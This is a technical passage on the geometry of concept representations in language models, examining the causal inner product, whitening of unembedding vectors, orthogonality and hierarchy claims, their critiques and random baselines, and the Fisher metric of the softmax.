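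This is an instance of the conversion between probes and displacements. For contexts, γ̄_W is a probe that measures the concept, and Mγ̄_W is a displacement that changes it. An analyst who knows M can therefore build a steering direction from a few word pairs. M is the matrix of the inner product on unembedding differences, so the matching inner product on contexts has the matrix M⁻¹.

Park and colleagues also use M to merge the two spaces. They multiply unembedding vectors by M^(1/2) and context embeddings by M^(−1/2), which turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product. The shared word-pair difference, the probe and the steering vector then all point in the same direction.

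### A formula from the vocabulary

Finding M by collecting thousands of concepts and solving for orthogonality is no easier than finding the steering directions themselves. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, the readings λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are independent when the concepts W and Z are separable. For example, learning that the token is French rather than English should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof needs only that the readings be uncorrelated.

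Let u₁, …, u_d be the unembedding directions of d mutually separable concepts, and suppose these directions form a basis. Let U be the matrix whose columns are these directions. The derivation has four steps.

1. Orthogonality means that UᵀMU is a diagonal matrix C. Its entries c₁, …, c_d are the squared lengths of the concept directions under M. Hence M = U⁻ᵀCU⁻¹.
2. The steering direction for concept i is Mu_i, which is c_i times the i-th column of U⁻ᵀ. Its dot product with a token's vector γ is therefore proportional to the token's i-th coordinate in the basis of concepts.
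3. By assumption, these coordinates are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If Σ = Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, then U⁻¹ΣU⁻ᵀ is a diagonal matrix S, whose entries s_i are the variances of the coordinates.
4. Inverting gives Σ⁻¹ = U⁻ᵀS⁻¹U⁻¹. This has the same form as M, with c_i = 1/s_i.

So Σ⁻¹ is a causal inner product, and an analyst can compute it from the unembedding matrix without identifying a single concept. Park and colleagues use it in all their experiments:

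M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the four royal words, with "king" at the origin, "queen" at (1, 1), "roi" at (1, −1) and "reine" at (2, 0). The covariance matrix is then diag(1/2, 1/2), so M = diag(2, 2), and the two concepts are orthogonal under M.

If the vocabulary lacks "reine", the assumption fails, because every remaining French word is male. The covariance of the remaining three words is diag(2/9, 2/3), M is diag(4.5, 1.5), and the cosine between the two concepts is 0.5. One missing word would have little effect among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, but such gaps are common. For example, LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, "prin" and "cess".

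With this M, the inner product of two concept directions is the covariance, over the vocabulary, of the scores that tokens receive on the two concepts. The scores are Σ⁻¹γ̄_W·γ and Σ⁻¹γ̄_Z·γ, and their covariance is γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹γ̄_Z. A cosine under M is therefore the correlation between the two scores. Park and colleagues report that their estimated inner product satisfies the uncorrelatedness assumption. If one computes the steering directions as Σ⁻¹γ̄, however, that check yields the same numbers as the inner products themselves, so it adds no independent evidence.

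The uniform distribution over tokens is also a choice. Park and colleagues defend it by pointing out that concepts that can vary independently may well be correlated in natural text. But it gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the". Yokoi (2024) observes in *Zipfian Whitening* that most methods for correcting the skew of word vectors implicitly make the same choice. He found that weighting each word by its actual frequency before whitening improved performance on language tasks beyond established baselines. This result doesn't test whether separable concepts are orthogonal, but it means that "whiten the unembedding vectors" can refer to more than one procedure. Park and colleagues later used a geometry based on the model's next-token probabilities in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

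### What happens under a change of coordinates

The causal inner product removes the ambiguity that results from reparametrising the softmax. Replacing every γ by Aγ + β changes Σ to AΣAᵀ, since the constant β doesn't affect a covariance. The inverse of Σ therefore becomes A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹. This is the same rule for M as before, so every inner product between concept directions keeps its value.

The steering direction also transforms correctly, in the same way as a context embedding. In the new model it is A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹(Aγ̄_W) = A⁻ᵀ(Σ⁻¹γ̄_W), which is A⁻ᵀ times the old direction.

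For the four royal words, stretching the second axis by two changes the covariance from diag(1/2, 1/2) to diag(1/2, 2), and M from diag(2, 2) to diag(2, 1/2). The concept differences are now (1, 2) and (1, −2), and their inner product under M is 2 − 4/2 = 0, as before. The default dot product gave a cosine of −0.6 in the stretched model.

The limits that Yao and colleagues place on cosines and on converting probes apply to a fixed inner product. The causal inner product avoids them because an analyst recomputes its matrix from each model's unembedding vectors. Two analysts using different parametrisations of the same model will therefore get the same causal cosines, provided they use the same tokens and token weights.

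### The parameters that remain free

Orthogonality between separable concepts does not determine M completely. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, but d mutually separable concepts give one equation per pair, or d(d − 1)/2 in total, which leaves d degrees of freedom. For LLaMA-2-7B, where d = 4,096, there are 8,386,560 equations for 8,390,656 independent entries.

The free parameters are the squared lengths c₁, …, c_d in the derivation. Any positive values make the same concepts orthogonal. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves every cosine unchanged, so angles depend only on their 4,095 independent ratios. Park and colleagues represent this freedom as a diagonal matrix D, set D to the identity, and state that they have no principle for picking a unique D. This choice is equivalent to c_i = 1/s_i, which gives every concept's coordinate a variance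 of 1 across the vocabulary.

The practical advantage of this choice is that, up to an overall factor, it is the only one an analyst can compute from Σ alone. Any other set of relative lengths requires knowing the concept directions. But invariance under reparametrisation is not a reason to prefer it, because if we hold c₁, …, c_d fixed and replace U by AU, M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹ whatever the values of the c_i.

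The steering directions of the basis concepts don't depend on this choice. Mu_i is c_i times a fixed vector, so changing c_i only changes its length. A concept that mixes them is different. If its direction is u₁ + u₂, the steering direction is

M(u₁ + u₂) = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the first two columns of U⁻ᵀ. This vector turns towards w₂ as c₂ grows.

We can see the effect by weighting the four royal words in two different ways. In the first weighting, each word has 25 per cent. In the second, "king" and "queen" have 45 per cent each, and "roi" and "reine" have 5 per cent each. Sex and language are uncorrelated in both cases, so both weightings yield a causal inner product. The mixed concept in the table is the change from "king" to "reine", which alters both sex and language.

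| Quantity | Equal weights | 90 per cent English |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of male⇒female | 4 | 4 |
| Squared length of English⇒French | 4 | 11.1 |
| Steering direction for male⇒female | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Steering direction for English⇒French | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Steering direction for king⇒reine | (1, 0) | (1, −0.47) |
| Cosine between male⇒female and king⇒reine | 0.71 | 0.51 |

When the analyst averages over the word list with equal weights, steering from "king" to "reine" raises the log odds of "queen" and of "roi" against "king" by the same amount. When the list is mostly English words, steering raises the log odds of "roi" 2.8 times as much as those of "queen". Both displacements respect causal separability and the model is the same, so the difference comes entirely from how common French words are in the list.

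This matters because a d-dimensional space can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If a model represents more than d concepts linearly, and d of their directions form a basis, the other directions are linear combinations of those d. Separable pairs among these combinations could further narrow the choice of inner product. For example, if a concept with direction u₁ + u₂ were separable from one with direction u₁ − u₂, orthogonality would require c₁ = c₂. Enough such pairs would either determine all the relative lengths or impose contradictory constraints, in which case no causal inner product exists. Park and colleagues assume that one exists when they derive the formula.

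### Tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most came from a standard collection of word analogies and concerned grammar, such as verb endings, plurals and comparatives. Others included male⇒female, lower⇒upper (capitalisation), frequent⇒infrequent and four pairs of languages. The number of word pairs ranged from 4 for pronoun⇒possessive to 63 for noun⇒plural. Every word had to be a single token, and this requirement introduced some noise because short French words, such as "est" (east), are also fragments of English ones, such as "estuary".

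They first tested whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. For each pair, they projected its difference onto the average difference of the other pairs. They then did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The counterfactual pairs lined up with the average much better than the random pairs did, except for thing⇒part, the failure mentioned earlier. The 13 pairs for thing⇒part included "bus" and "seats", and they may have failed to line up because a part can relate to its whole in many ways. The comparison uses the causal inner product because measuring how nearly parallel noisy differences are requires a metric, although exact parallelism does not.

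Park and colleagues then computed the inner product of every pair of concepts, and most values were close to zero. The larger ones formed blocks of related concepts, such as the verb endings and the languages. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. They suggest that this reflects spelling rules, which are similar in French and Spanish but different in English and German.

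They then repeated the calculation with the Euclidean inner product, and added Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google.

| Concepts compared | Euclidean | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Most separable pairs in LLaMA-2 | Near zero | Near zero |
| Frequent⇒infrequent with many separable concepts in LLaMA-2 | High | Much lower |
| English⇒French with French⇒German or French⇒Spanish in LLaMA-2 | Low | High |
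| Separable pairs in Gemma-2B | No clear relation to meaning | Near zero |

Park and colleagues find it surprising that the Euclidean inner product works as well as it does in LLaMA-2. They suggest that the initial weights or some side effect of training may tend to make the unembedding vectors vary about equally in all directions. Σ would then be close to a multiple of the identity, and the two inner products would nearly agree. The third row supports the causal version. If each language had its own vector, all perpendicular and equally long, two language contrasts would have a cosine of 0.5 in absolute value when they share a language and 0 when they don't. The causal inner product roughly reproduces this pattern for English⇒French, including a value near zero with German⇒Spanish.

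Gemma-2B is stronger evidence against the default inner product, since ordinary cosines reflect meaning in only one of two models trained for the same task. Park and colleagues point out that Gemma uses the same vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them, which could make the origin of the space meaningful. This can't fully explain the difference, because a shift of the origin cancels when one word's vector is subtracted from another's, so it doesn't affect cosines between concepts. Sharing the vectors would also have to change the shape of their distribution.

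The near-zero values under Cov(γ)⁻¹ are weaker evidence than they look, because whitening can make directions nearly orthogonal by itself.

In the steering experiment, Park and colleagues converted word-pair directions into displacements with λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. They used 15 prompts for which LLaMA-2's most probable next word was "king", including "Arthur was a legendary" and "The lion is the". Adding the male⇒female displacement raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" but not those of "King" against "king". Adding the French⇒Spanish displacement changed neither. For the earlier prompt "Long live the", the five most probable words at the highest strength were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

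The log odds in this experiment repeat information from the table of inner products. Adding αλ̄_C changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by αλ̄_C·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which doesn't depend on the context, so the shift is the same for all 15 prompts. Only the ranking of words over the whole vocabulary depends on the prompt. If γ(queen) − γ(king) lies close to the male⇒female direction, this shift is roughly proportional to the causal inner product between C and male⇒female. For the same reason, Euclidean steering in LLaMA-2 should have small side effects for most separable concepts and larger ones for frequent⇒infrequent. The experiment confirms that a displacement built from word pairs works, but it doesn't test the choice of D, which has no effect on the steering directions of mutually separable concepts that form a basis.

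### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to such concepts, working in the merged space where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product.

They call one attribute subordinate to another if every token with the first also has the second. For example, "mammal" is subordinate to "animal". Steering towards "animal" should raise the probability of animal words without changing the relative probabilities of mammal and bird words. They therefore require that steering along a concept's direction leave both separable and subordinate concepts unaffected.

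This requirement gives the direction a length. If "dog" had a larger dot product with the animal direction than "cat", steering towards animals would also favour dogs over cats. So every animal word must have the same dot product b with a unit vector in the animal direction, and with a suitable origin all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues make the animal vector b units long. Categories are then represented as shapes, such as a tetrahedron with the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish at its corners.

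Their main theorem concerns right angles within a hierarchy. If perfect vectors exist for all the features involved, the animal vector is orthogonal to the difference between mammal and bird, and to the difference between mammal and animal. The mammal vector is thus the animal vector plus a perpendicular component. Suppose that animal is (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). Mammal and bird then have a cosine of 0.8 because they share a long animal component. Lengthening that component to 3 preserves all the right angles but raises the cosine to 0.9, so the theorem doesn't determine how similar two siblings are. Park and colleagues conclude that, in sparse autoencoders, features for animal, mammal and bird will be hard to separate, whereas features for animal, mammal minus animal and bird minus animal would be cleanly distinct.

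They tested these predictions on Gemma-2B using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept only categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 for nouns and 364 for verbs. They estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, and scaled the readings so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For nouns, held-out members averaged close to 1 in most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0.

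They then added a contrast between two broad categories to the context and measured the change in log odds, averaged over token pairs. The standard deviation follows each average.

| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Narrower contrast | Change in that contrast's log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
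| Scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well, but the spread is not negligible. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds between a given mammal word and a given reptile word typically change by a factor of about three, up or down. Park and colleagues expected some variation, since training is unlikely to produce perfect vectors.

To test for right angles, they computed the cosine between each category's parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The cosine was close to zero. High dimension alone can't explain this, because if the child and parent vectors were unrelated, perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine would be −0.71. When they replaced the parent with a random category, the cosine was far from zero.

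In a second control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors, but the right angles persisted. This happened because the words for a child category are always a subset of the words for its parent, and that overlap produces orthogonality in the estimates. To break the overlap, they drew a separate random 70 per cent of words for each category. The original vectors then stayed near zero, while the shuffled ones moved to around −0.2. This is better evidence that the right angles reflect meaning than the control with random parents, though the gap is much smaller. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

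*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different explanation for the hierarchy, based on how often words appear near one another in text. It predicts from these statistics that successive principal components divide a family tree of words from its broadest branches to its narrowest. The pattern appeared in an older kind of word vector and also in language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. Because the prediction uses principal components, it relies on its own inner product.

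The method also covers only single-token words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, whom the method cannot place under "baseball player". That paper instead fits a linear map from a child concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's at a later one. Whitening the unembedding vectors applies only to the final layer, so Park and colleagues describe the geometry of the internal layers as an open question.

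### Languages and logical categories in 2026

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to eight European languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They formed a contrast for each of the 28 pairs of languages, using translated words as approximate counterfactual pairs. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions tended to involve related languages. For instance, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French texts from Spanish ones. They base their conclusions on these exceptions because whitening could account for the near-orthogonality of the other pairs.

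The paper treats contrasts with no shared language as causally separable, but on a strict reading of the definition they aren't, because a word that is French under English⇒French can't also be German or Spanish under German⇒Spanish. These contrasts would be nearly orthogonal anyway if the languages were about equally far apart. The 28 contrasts are also not 28 independent findings, because only seven of the differences between eight points are independent.

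English, German, Dutch and Swedish formed a rough tetrahedron approximately perpendicular to a direction for the Germanic family, as the hierarchical theory predicts. Steering along the language directions shifted log odds systematically but gave only limited control over the text the models generated. Marinov and colleagues warn that a safety filter or steering method built in one language could have side effects in a related one.

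Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, builds a logic on the merged space. He represents an attribute such as "has feathers" by a direction and a threshold, and a concept such as "bird" by the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. The overlap of two regions represents the combination of two concepts. Comparing a linear reading with a threshold doesn't involve measuring angles, so this construction depends less on the choice of inner product than the claims about orthogonality do. To score how far one concept includes another, Xiong also normalises each concept's list of readings to length 1. Lengthening one attribute's direction relative to the others would change these scores, so they depend on relative lengths that causal separability does not determine.

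## What orthogonality after whitening shows

Park and colleagues found near-zero causal inner products between most separable concepts, and right angles between a category's vector and the differences within that category. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost any concepts nearly orthogonal, including ones the model never learned. A near-zero value is usually weak evidence, as they argue, but random vectors do not reproduce everything Park and colleagues found.

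### Emotions, nonsense and random matrices

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on inputs that they thought should not produce the reported geometry.

- **Emotions.** They asked ChatGPT for words under six headings, including joy and sadness. They expected joy words to score negatively on the sadness axis, but in their plot of Gemma-2B's whitened vectors the joy words lay around zero.
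- **Nonsense.** They made up five categories of unrelated words, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The same right angles appeared, and the categories formed the corners of a shape, as the animal categories had.
- **A random matrix.** They replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. The right angles and the shapes were still there.

The tetrahedra are easy to explain, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of one, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie in one plane. The theory also predicts that each category's words cluster at its corner, which is a more demanding test.

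The emotion result is weaker than it looks. It first appeared in a LessWrong post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, where Kiho Park replied that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the difference sadness minus joy. If joy and sadness were perpendicular and equally long, these values would be 0 and 0.71. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.22 is about ten times the chance level. A positive value also fits the hierarchical theory, in which joy and sadness share an emotion component. Words on both lists would also raise the cosine, and the lists for anger and disgust do share "displeasure".

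A model can still be steered both ways after a transformation makes opposites orthogonal, contrary to what Golechha and colleagues argue. Subtracting a sadness vector might not promote joy, but adding the joy vector minus the sadness vector would raise the scores of joy words and lower those of sadness words.

### Why whitening makes a small vocabulary orthogonal

Whitening makes the tokens exactly orthogonal if there are no more of them than dimensions. Suppose a model has d tokens with linearly independent unembedding vectors, and let G be the d × d matrix with these vectors as its columns. If we whiten without first subtracting the mean, the inner products between all pairs of tokens are, up to a constant factor, the entries of

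Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G = GᵀG⁻ᵀG⁻¹G = I.

The token vectors are therefore orthogonal to each other and have the same length. G no longer appears in the result, so it is the same for a trained matrix and a random one. With fewer tokens than dimensions, the same proof works with a pseudoinverse.

Park and colleagues subtract the mean, so the token vectors sum to zero and cannot all be orthogonal. With n tokens, every pair instead has a cosine of −1/(n − 1). But the differences between token vectors, which represent concepts, have the same angles as they would without the subtraction, because the mean cancels.

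Golechha and colleagues show how any hierarchy satisfies the theory after whitening. Take a vocabulary of six letters, call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". After whitening, each letter has its own perpendicular axis. The blegg vector is the average of its three members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are perpendicular, as the theory predicts, even though the categories are meaningless.

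### The baseline for a real vocabulary

Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all orthogonal. It does, however, fix the total amount of overlap. Let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the centred and whitened token vectors. Whitening means that XᵀX = nI, so the squared inner products between all pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, add up to

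tr[(XXᵀ)²] = tr[(XᵀX)²] = n²d.

If the vectors are equally long, the average squared cosine between two different tokens is therefore

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For Gemma-2B the square root of this is 0.022, nearly equal to 1/√d. For LLaMA-2-7B, with 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, it is 0.015. Training can affect which pairs of tokens overlap more than others, but not this average.

Golechha and colleagues derive a baseline of 1/√d from random vectors, because the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. They conclude that an inner product would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to count as evidence. Even that would not be enough for a single pair, since chance often produces smaller values. A large set of pairs consistently closer to zero than chance would be informative, and so would values well above the baseline.

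Experiments with other models also show that near-orthogonality arises easily. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening brought the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models, however skewed they had been. Much of this comes from subtracting the mean, because the inner products between vectors that sum to zero average close to zero. Near-orthogonality can also arise without whitening. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) used a computer search to place 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions with no cosine above 0.066.

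Marinov and colleagues take near-zero entries in a table of causal inner products as a sign of approximate separability, but most pairs of unrelated directions would also produce near-zero entries.

### Only further concepts can test a metric

Near-zero values mean even less if an analyst chooses the metric to produce them. Let U be a matrix whose columns are any d linearly independent concept directions. With M = (UUᵀ)⁻¹,

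UᵀMU = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹U = I,

so all d directions are orthogonal under M. Park and colleagues' 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 form 351 pairs, and an analyst could choose M to make every pair orthogonal. The result would say nothing about the model unless the same M also gave the right answer for concepts that played no part in choosing it.

Cov(γ)⁻¹ avoids this problem because Park and colleagues computed it from the vocabulary without using any concepts, so all 351 pairs test it. But the inner products of separable pairs would also be near zero by chance, so the related pairs are more informative. Their large inner products form blocks, such as the one for verb endings, which chance alone would not produce.

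But shared words could produce some of these blocks. For example, "walking" minus "walk" and "walked" minus "walk" illustrate two different concepts, but both differences contain the vector for "walk". Even if the three word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5. Estimating the two concepts from different verbs would remove this effect. The overlap between capitalisation and several language pairs is harder to explain this way, unless those lists share words too.

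The comparison between metrics in Gemma is also ambiguous. Park and colleagues found that the right angles between a parent category and its child-minus-parent difference disappear if they subtract the mean but don't whiten. They take this as support for the causal inner product, but we would also expect it if whitening created the angles. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found features with no coherent meaning. This suggests that whitening is useful preparation, but the paper supports the finding with examples rather than a score.

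Yao and colleagues describe the dispute as a question of which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Naming the inner product is necessary, but the claim also needs a comparison with vectors that carry no meaning, because random vectors pass the same test under the same inner product.

### Controls that separate meaning from chance

Park conceded that the first version of the paper on hierarchies lacked sufficient baselines. The next version added the controls with shuffled vectors, random parents and separate samples of words.

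The blegg example shows why overlapping word lists produce right angles even when the vectors are shuffled. When the word vectors are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of the child's average with the parent's is about equal to the squared length of the parent's average. Subtracting the parent's average from the child's therefore leaves a vector nearly perpendicular to the parent's average.

Using separate 70 per cent samples breaks this equality. With these samples, if the vectors are random, the averages are plain and the child has a third of its parent's words, the expected cosine is about −0.19, close to what Park and colleagues observed after shuffling. The trained vectors give values near zero, which suggests that the words in a category share a component that any large sample picks up.

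| Measurement on Gemma-2B | Shuffled vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of child minus parent with parent, all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, with separate 70 per cent samples | Around −0.2 | Near 0 |
| Average score of held-out members on their category (theory: 1) | Near 0 | Close to 1 |
| Cosine between sibling categories, such as mammal and bird | Near 0 | Clearly positive |

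The scores of held-out words are the best evidence here that the category vectors reflect meaning, because whitening alone cannot distinguish unseen animal words from other words. Whitening alone also doesn't explain the positive cosines between siblings. However, neither result requires the hierarchy to be exactly orthogonal.

### What interventions add

Steering can test more than orthogonality, since a displacement should change its own concept as well as leave other concepts unchanged. At the softmax, though, checking that other concepts stay unchanged only repeats the test for orthogonality. After whitening, scores along any direction of length 1 have a variance of 1 across the vocabulary. A random displacement of that length therefore changes the log odds between two random tokens by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.41). When Park and colleagues steered from plant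 to animal, the log odds of reptile against mammal words changed by −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22, which is about what a random displacement would have produced.

A random displacement would not have raised the log odds of animal against plant words by 5.13. However, Park and colleagues measured this effect on the same words they used to estimate the displacement. If the category vectors were plain averages, two shuffled categories of 150 words each would give a rise of √(2 × 2,048/150), or about 5.2. The intended effect therefore needs testing on held-out words too. The held-out scores in the table suggest that it would also appear on those words.

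Orthogonality is not necessary for separate control either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that two features can have almost the same representation direction and still be separately readable. A feature's probe can also be almost perpendicular to its representation direction. Neither is possible if the representation vectors and probes must all have lengths close to 1, so conclusions based only on angles rely on an assumption about lengths.

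A stronger causal test would check more than the parent category. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* distinguishes successfully steering a parent relation from making an edit that is consistent with the rest of the hierarchy. For example, an edit that turns an athlete into a scientist should also change the broader categories the person belongs to.

### Tests from 2026

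Nava and Wyart ran several of these controls in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They compared the principal components of Gemma-2B's vectors with those predicted by a model in which words co-occur less often the further apart they are in WordNet. The match was much better than with shuffled labels. The results were similar with and without whitening, so whitening did not create this pattern.

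They then built vectors from their co-occurrence model alone and measured the angle between each parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector. These angles were also close to, but not exactly, 90 degrees, while random parents gave clearly different angles. So word statistics can produce geometry that passes the random-parent control without any mechanism that keeps the concepts separately controllable.

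In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) applied Park and colleagues' estimator to mathematical structures such as groups and rings. The right angles between parent vectors and parent-child differences did not appear. Because he defined the concepts by texts rather than single tokens, his finding limits how far Park and colleagues' result extends but doesn't contradict it for unembedding vectors. In a wider analysis, he found that ordinary concept vectors reflected how closely two structures were related but not which included the other. Word statistics from the same texts captured this closeness at least as well, and once he removed what those statistics explained, the concept vectors no longer reflected it.

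The choice of random baseline can also change a result. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tests whether concept directions avoid the directions along which activations vary most. The concept directions avoided them in all 17 models when compared with a uniform baseline, but in only 13 when compared with matched random directions.

None of these studies tests the causal inner product on separable and related concept pairs while keeping the words for each concept separate. Such a test would fix the list of separable pairs in advance, estimate each direction from its own words, and repeat the calculation with shuffled vectors. The results could then show which metric best distinguishes related pairs from separable ones. Whitening brings most cosines close to zero, but that does not guarantee that it will distinguish the two kinds of pairs.

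### Which tokens the covariance counts

The causal inner product also depends on the equal weight that Park and colleagues give every token. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives a formula that makes the effect of this choice clear. Under the causal inner product, the length of a context displacement v is

√(vᵀCov(γ)v),

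which is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes that v makes to the token scores. A displacement is long if it changes the scores of many tokens by different amounts, even if the model would almost never produce those tokens.

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, therefore affects the metric. A vocabulary may contain separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and each copy increases that word's weight in the covariance. Adding French words or fragments of code also changes the covariance. LLaMA-2 and Gemma have vocabularies of very different sizes, so differences between their causal cosines may partly reflect their tokenisers.

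Weighting tokens by their frequency in text can make separable concepts non-orthogonal. Suppose "king" and "queen" each make up 40 per cent of the uses of four royal words, "roi" 15 per cent and "reine" 5 per cent. The correlation between being female and being French is then −0.2. In this two-dimensional example, the cosine between the two concepts under the inverse covariance is minus that correlation, or 0.2. With equal weights, it is 0. Park and colleagues avoid text frequencies for this reason.

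For other purposes, frequency weights can work much better than uniform ones. Yokoi and colleagues point out that an unembedding or word-vector matrix has one row for each distinct word, even though "the" is over a million times as frequent as "isotropy" in large English corpora. They compared uniform and frequency weights on a benchmark that measures how well the similarity between sentence vectors matches human judgements.

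| Vectors | Unprocessed | Whitened, equal weights | Whitened, frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

GloVe and word2vec store one vector per word, while BERT and RoBERTa compute a new vector each time a word occurs. A covariance computed from occurrences therefore counts frequent words more often. To weight words equally for BERT and RoBERTa, Yokoi and colleagues scaled each vector down according to its word's frequency. Similarly, a covariance of a language model's activations on ordinary text, such as LEACE uses, reflects word frequency by default, but the covariance of its unembedding vectors does not.

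Frequency weighting, unlike equal weighting, also made the vectors of rarer, more informative words longer. But these results don't show that researchers should weight a language model's unembedding vectors by frequency, since Yokoi and colleagues group ordinary softmax training with the models that assume equal weights. They also got better scores when they took the frequencies from the evaluation data, so the best weighting depends partly on the task.

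In hidden layers, the analyst also has to choose a sample of texts. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes whitened cosines between two directions at each layer, using the covariance of activations from 600 prompts, half from a set of harmful requests and half from a set of general instructions. The cosine fell from 0.47 at the first layer to −0.23 at one of the later layers.

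Adding 0.001 to the variance in every direction made each covariance invertible. In a model with more than 600 dimensions, the sample has no variance in some directions, so the inverse multiplies the components there by 1,000. The whitened cosine can then depend heavily on these directions and on the size of the added constant. Repeating the calculation with other prompts and other constants would show how much these choices contribute to the change of sign.

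## Metrics derived from the model's output distribution

The causal inner product gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, regardless of context. Several recent papers instead weight tokens by the model's next-token probabilities, so that the length of a displacement reflects how much it changes the output distribution. This inner product varies with context, so two directions can be orthogonal after one sentence but not after another.

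### The Fisher metric of the softmax

Let N(λ) be the logarithm of the softmax total, so that log P(y | λ) = λ·γ(y) − N(λ). Park and colleagues, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions before and after a step. For a displacement δ it equals

KL(λ ‖ λ + δ) = N(λ + δ) − N(λ) − δ·E[γ | λ],

where E[γ | λ] is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's probabilities. The first derivative of N is also E[γ | λ], so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivative of N is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the same probabilities. For a small step, therefore,

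KL ≈ ½ δᵀH(λ)δ, with H(λ) = Cov[γ | λ].

H(λ) is the matrix of the Fisher metric. A displacement δ changes the score of token y by δ·γ(y). The squared length of δ, δᵀHδ, is the variance of those changes, weighted by token probability. A displacement that raises the scores of all likely tokens equally has a length near zero, because the softmax cancels a common shift.

Reparametrising the softmax does not change this length. If every γ becomes Aγ + β, then H becomes AHAᵀ and δ becomes A⁻ᵀδ, so the factors of A cancel.

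### Čencov's uniqueness theorem

Čencov's theorem gives a reason to single out the Fisher metric beyond its independence from coordinates, a property shared by the causal inner product and the Euclidean distance between two lists of probabilities. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) states the theorem for a sequence of Riemannian metrics (inner products that can vary smoothly from point to point), one on the distributions over n outcomes for each n. If these metrics keep their values under sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that lose no information about which distribution produced them, then every metric in the sequence must be the Fisher metric times a constant.

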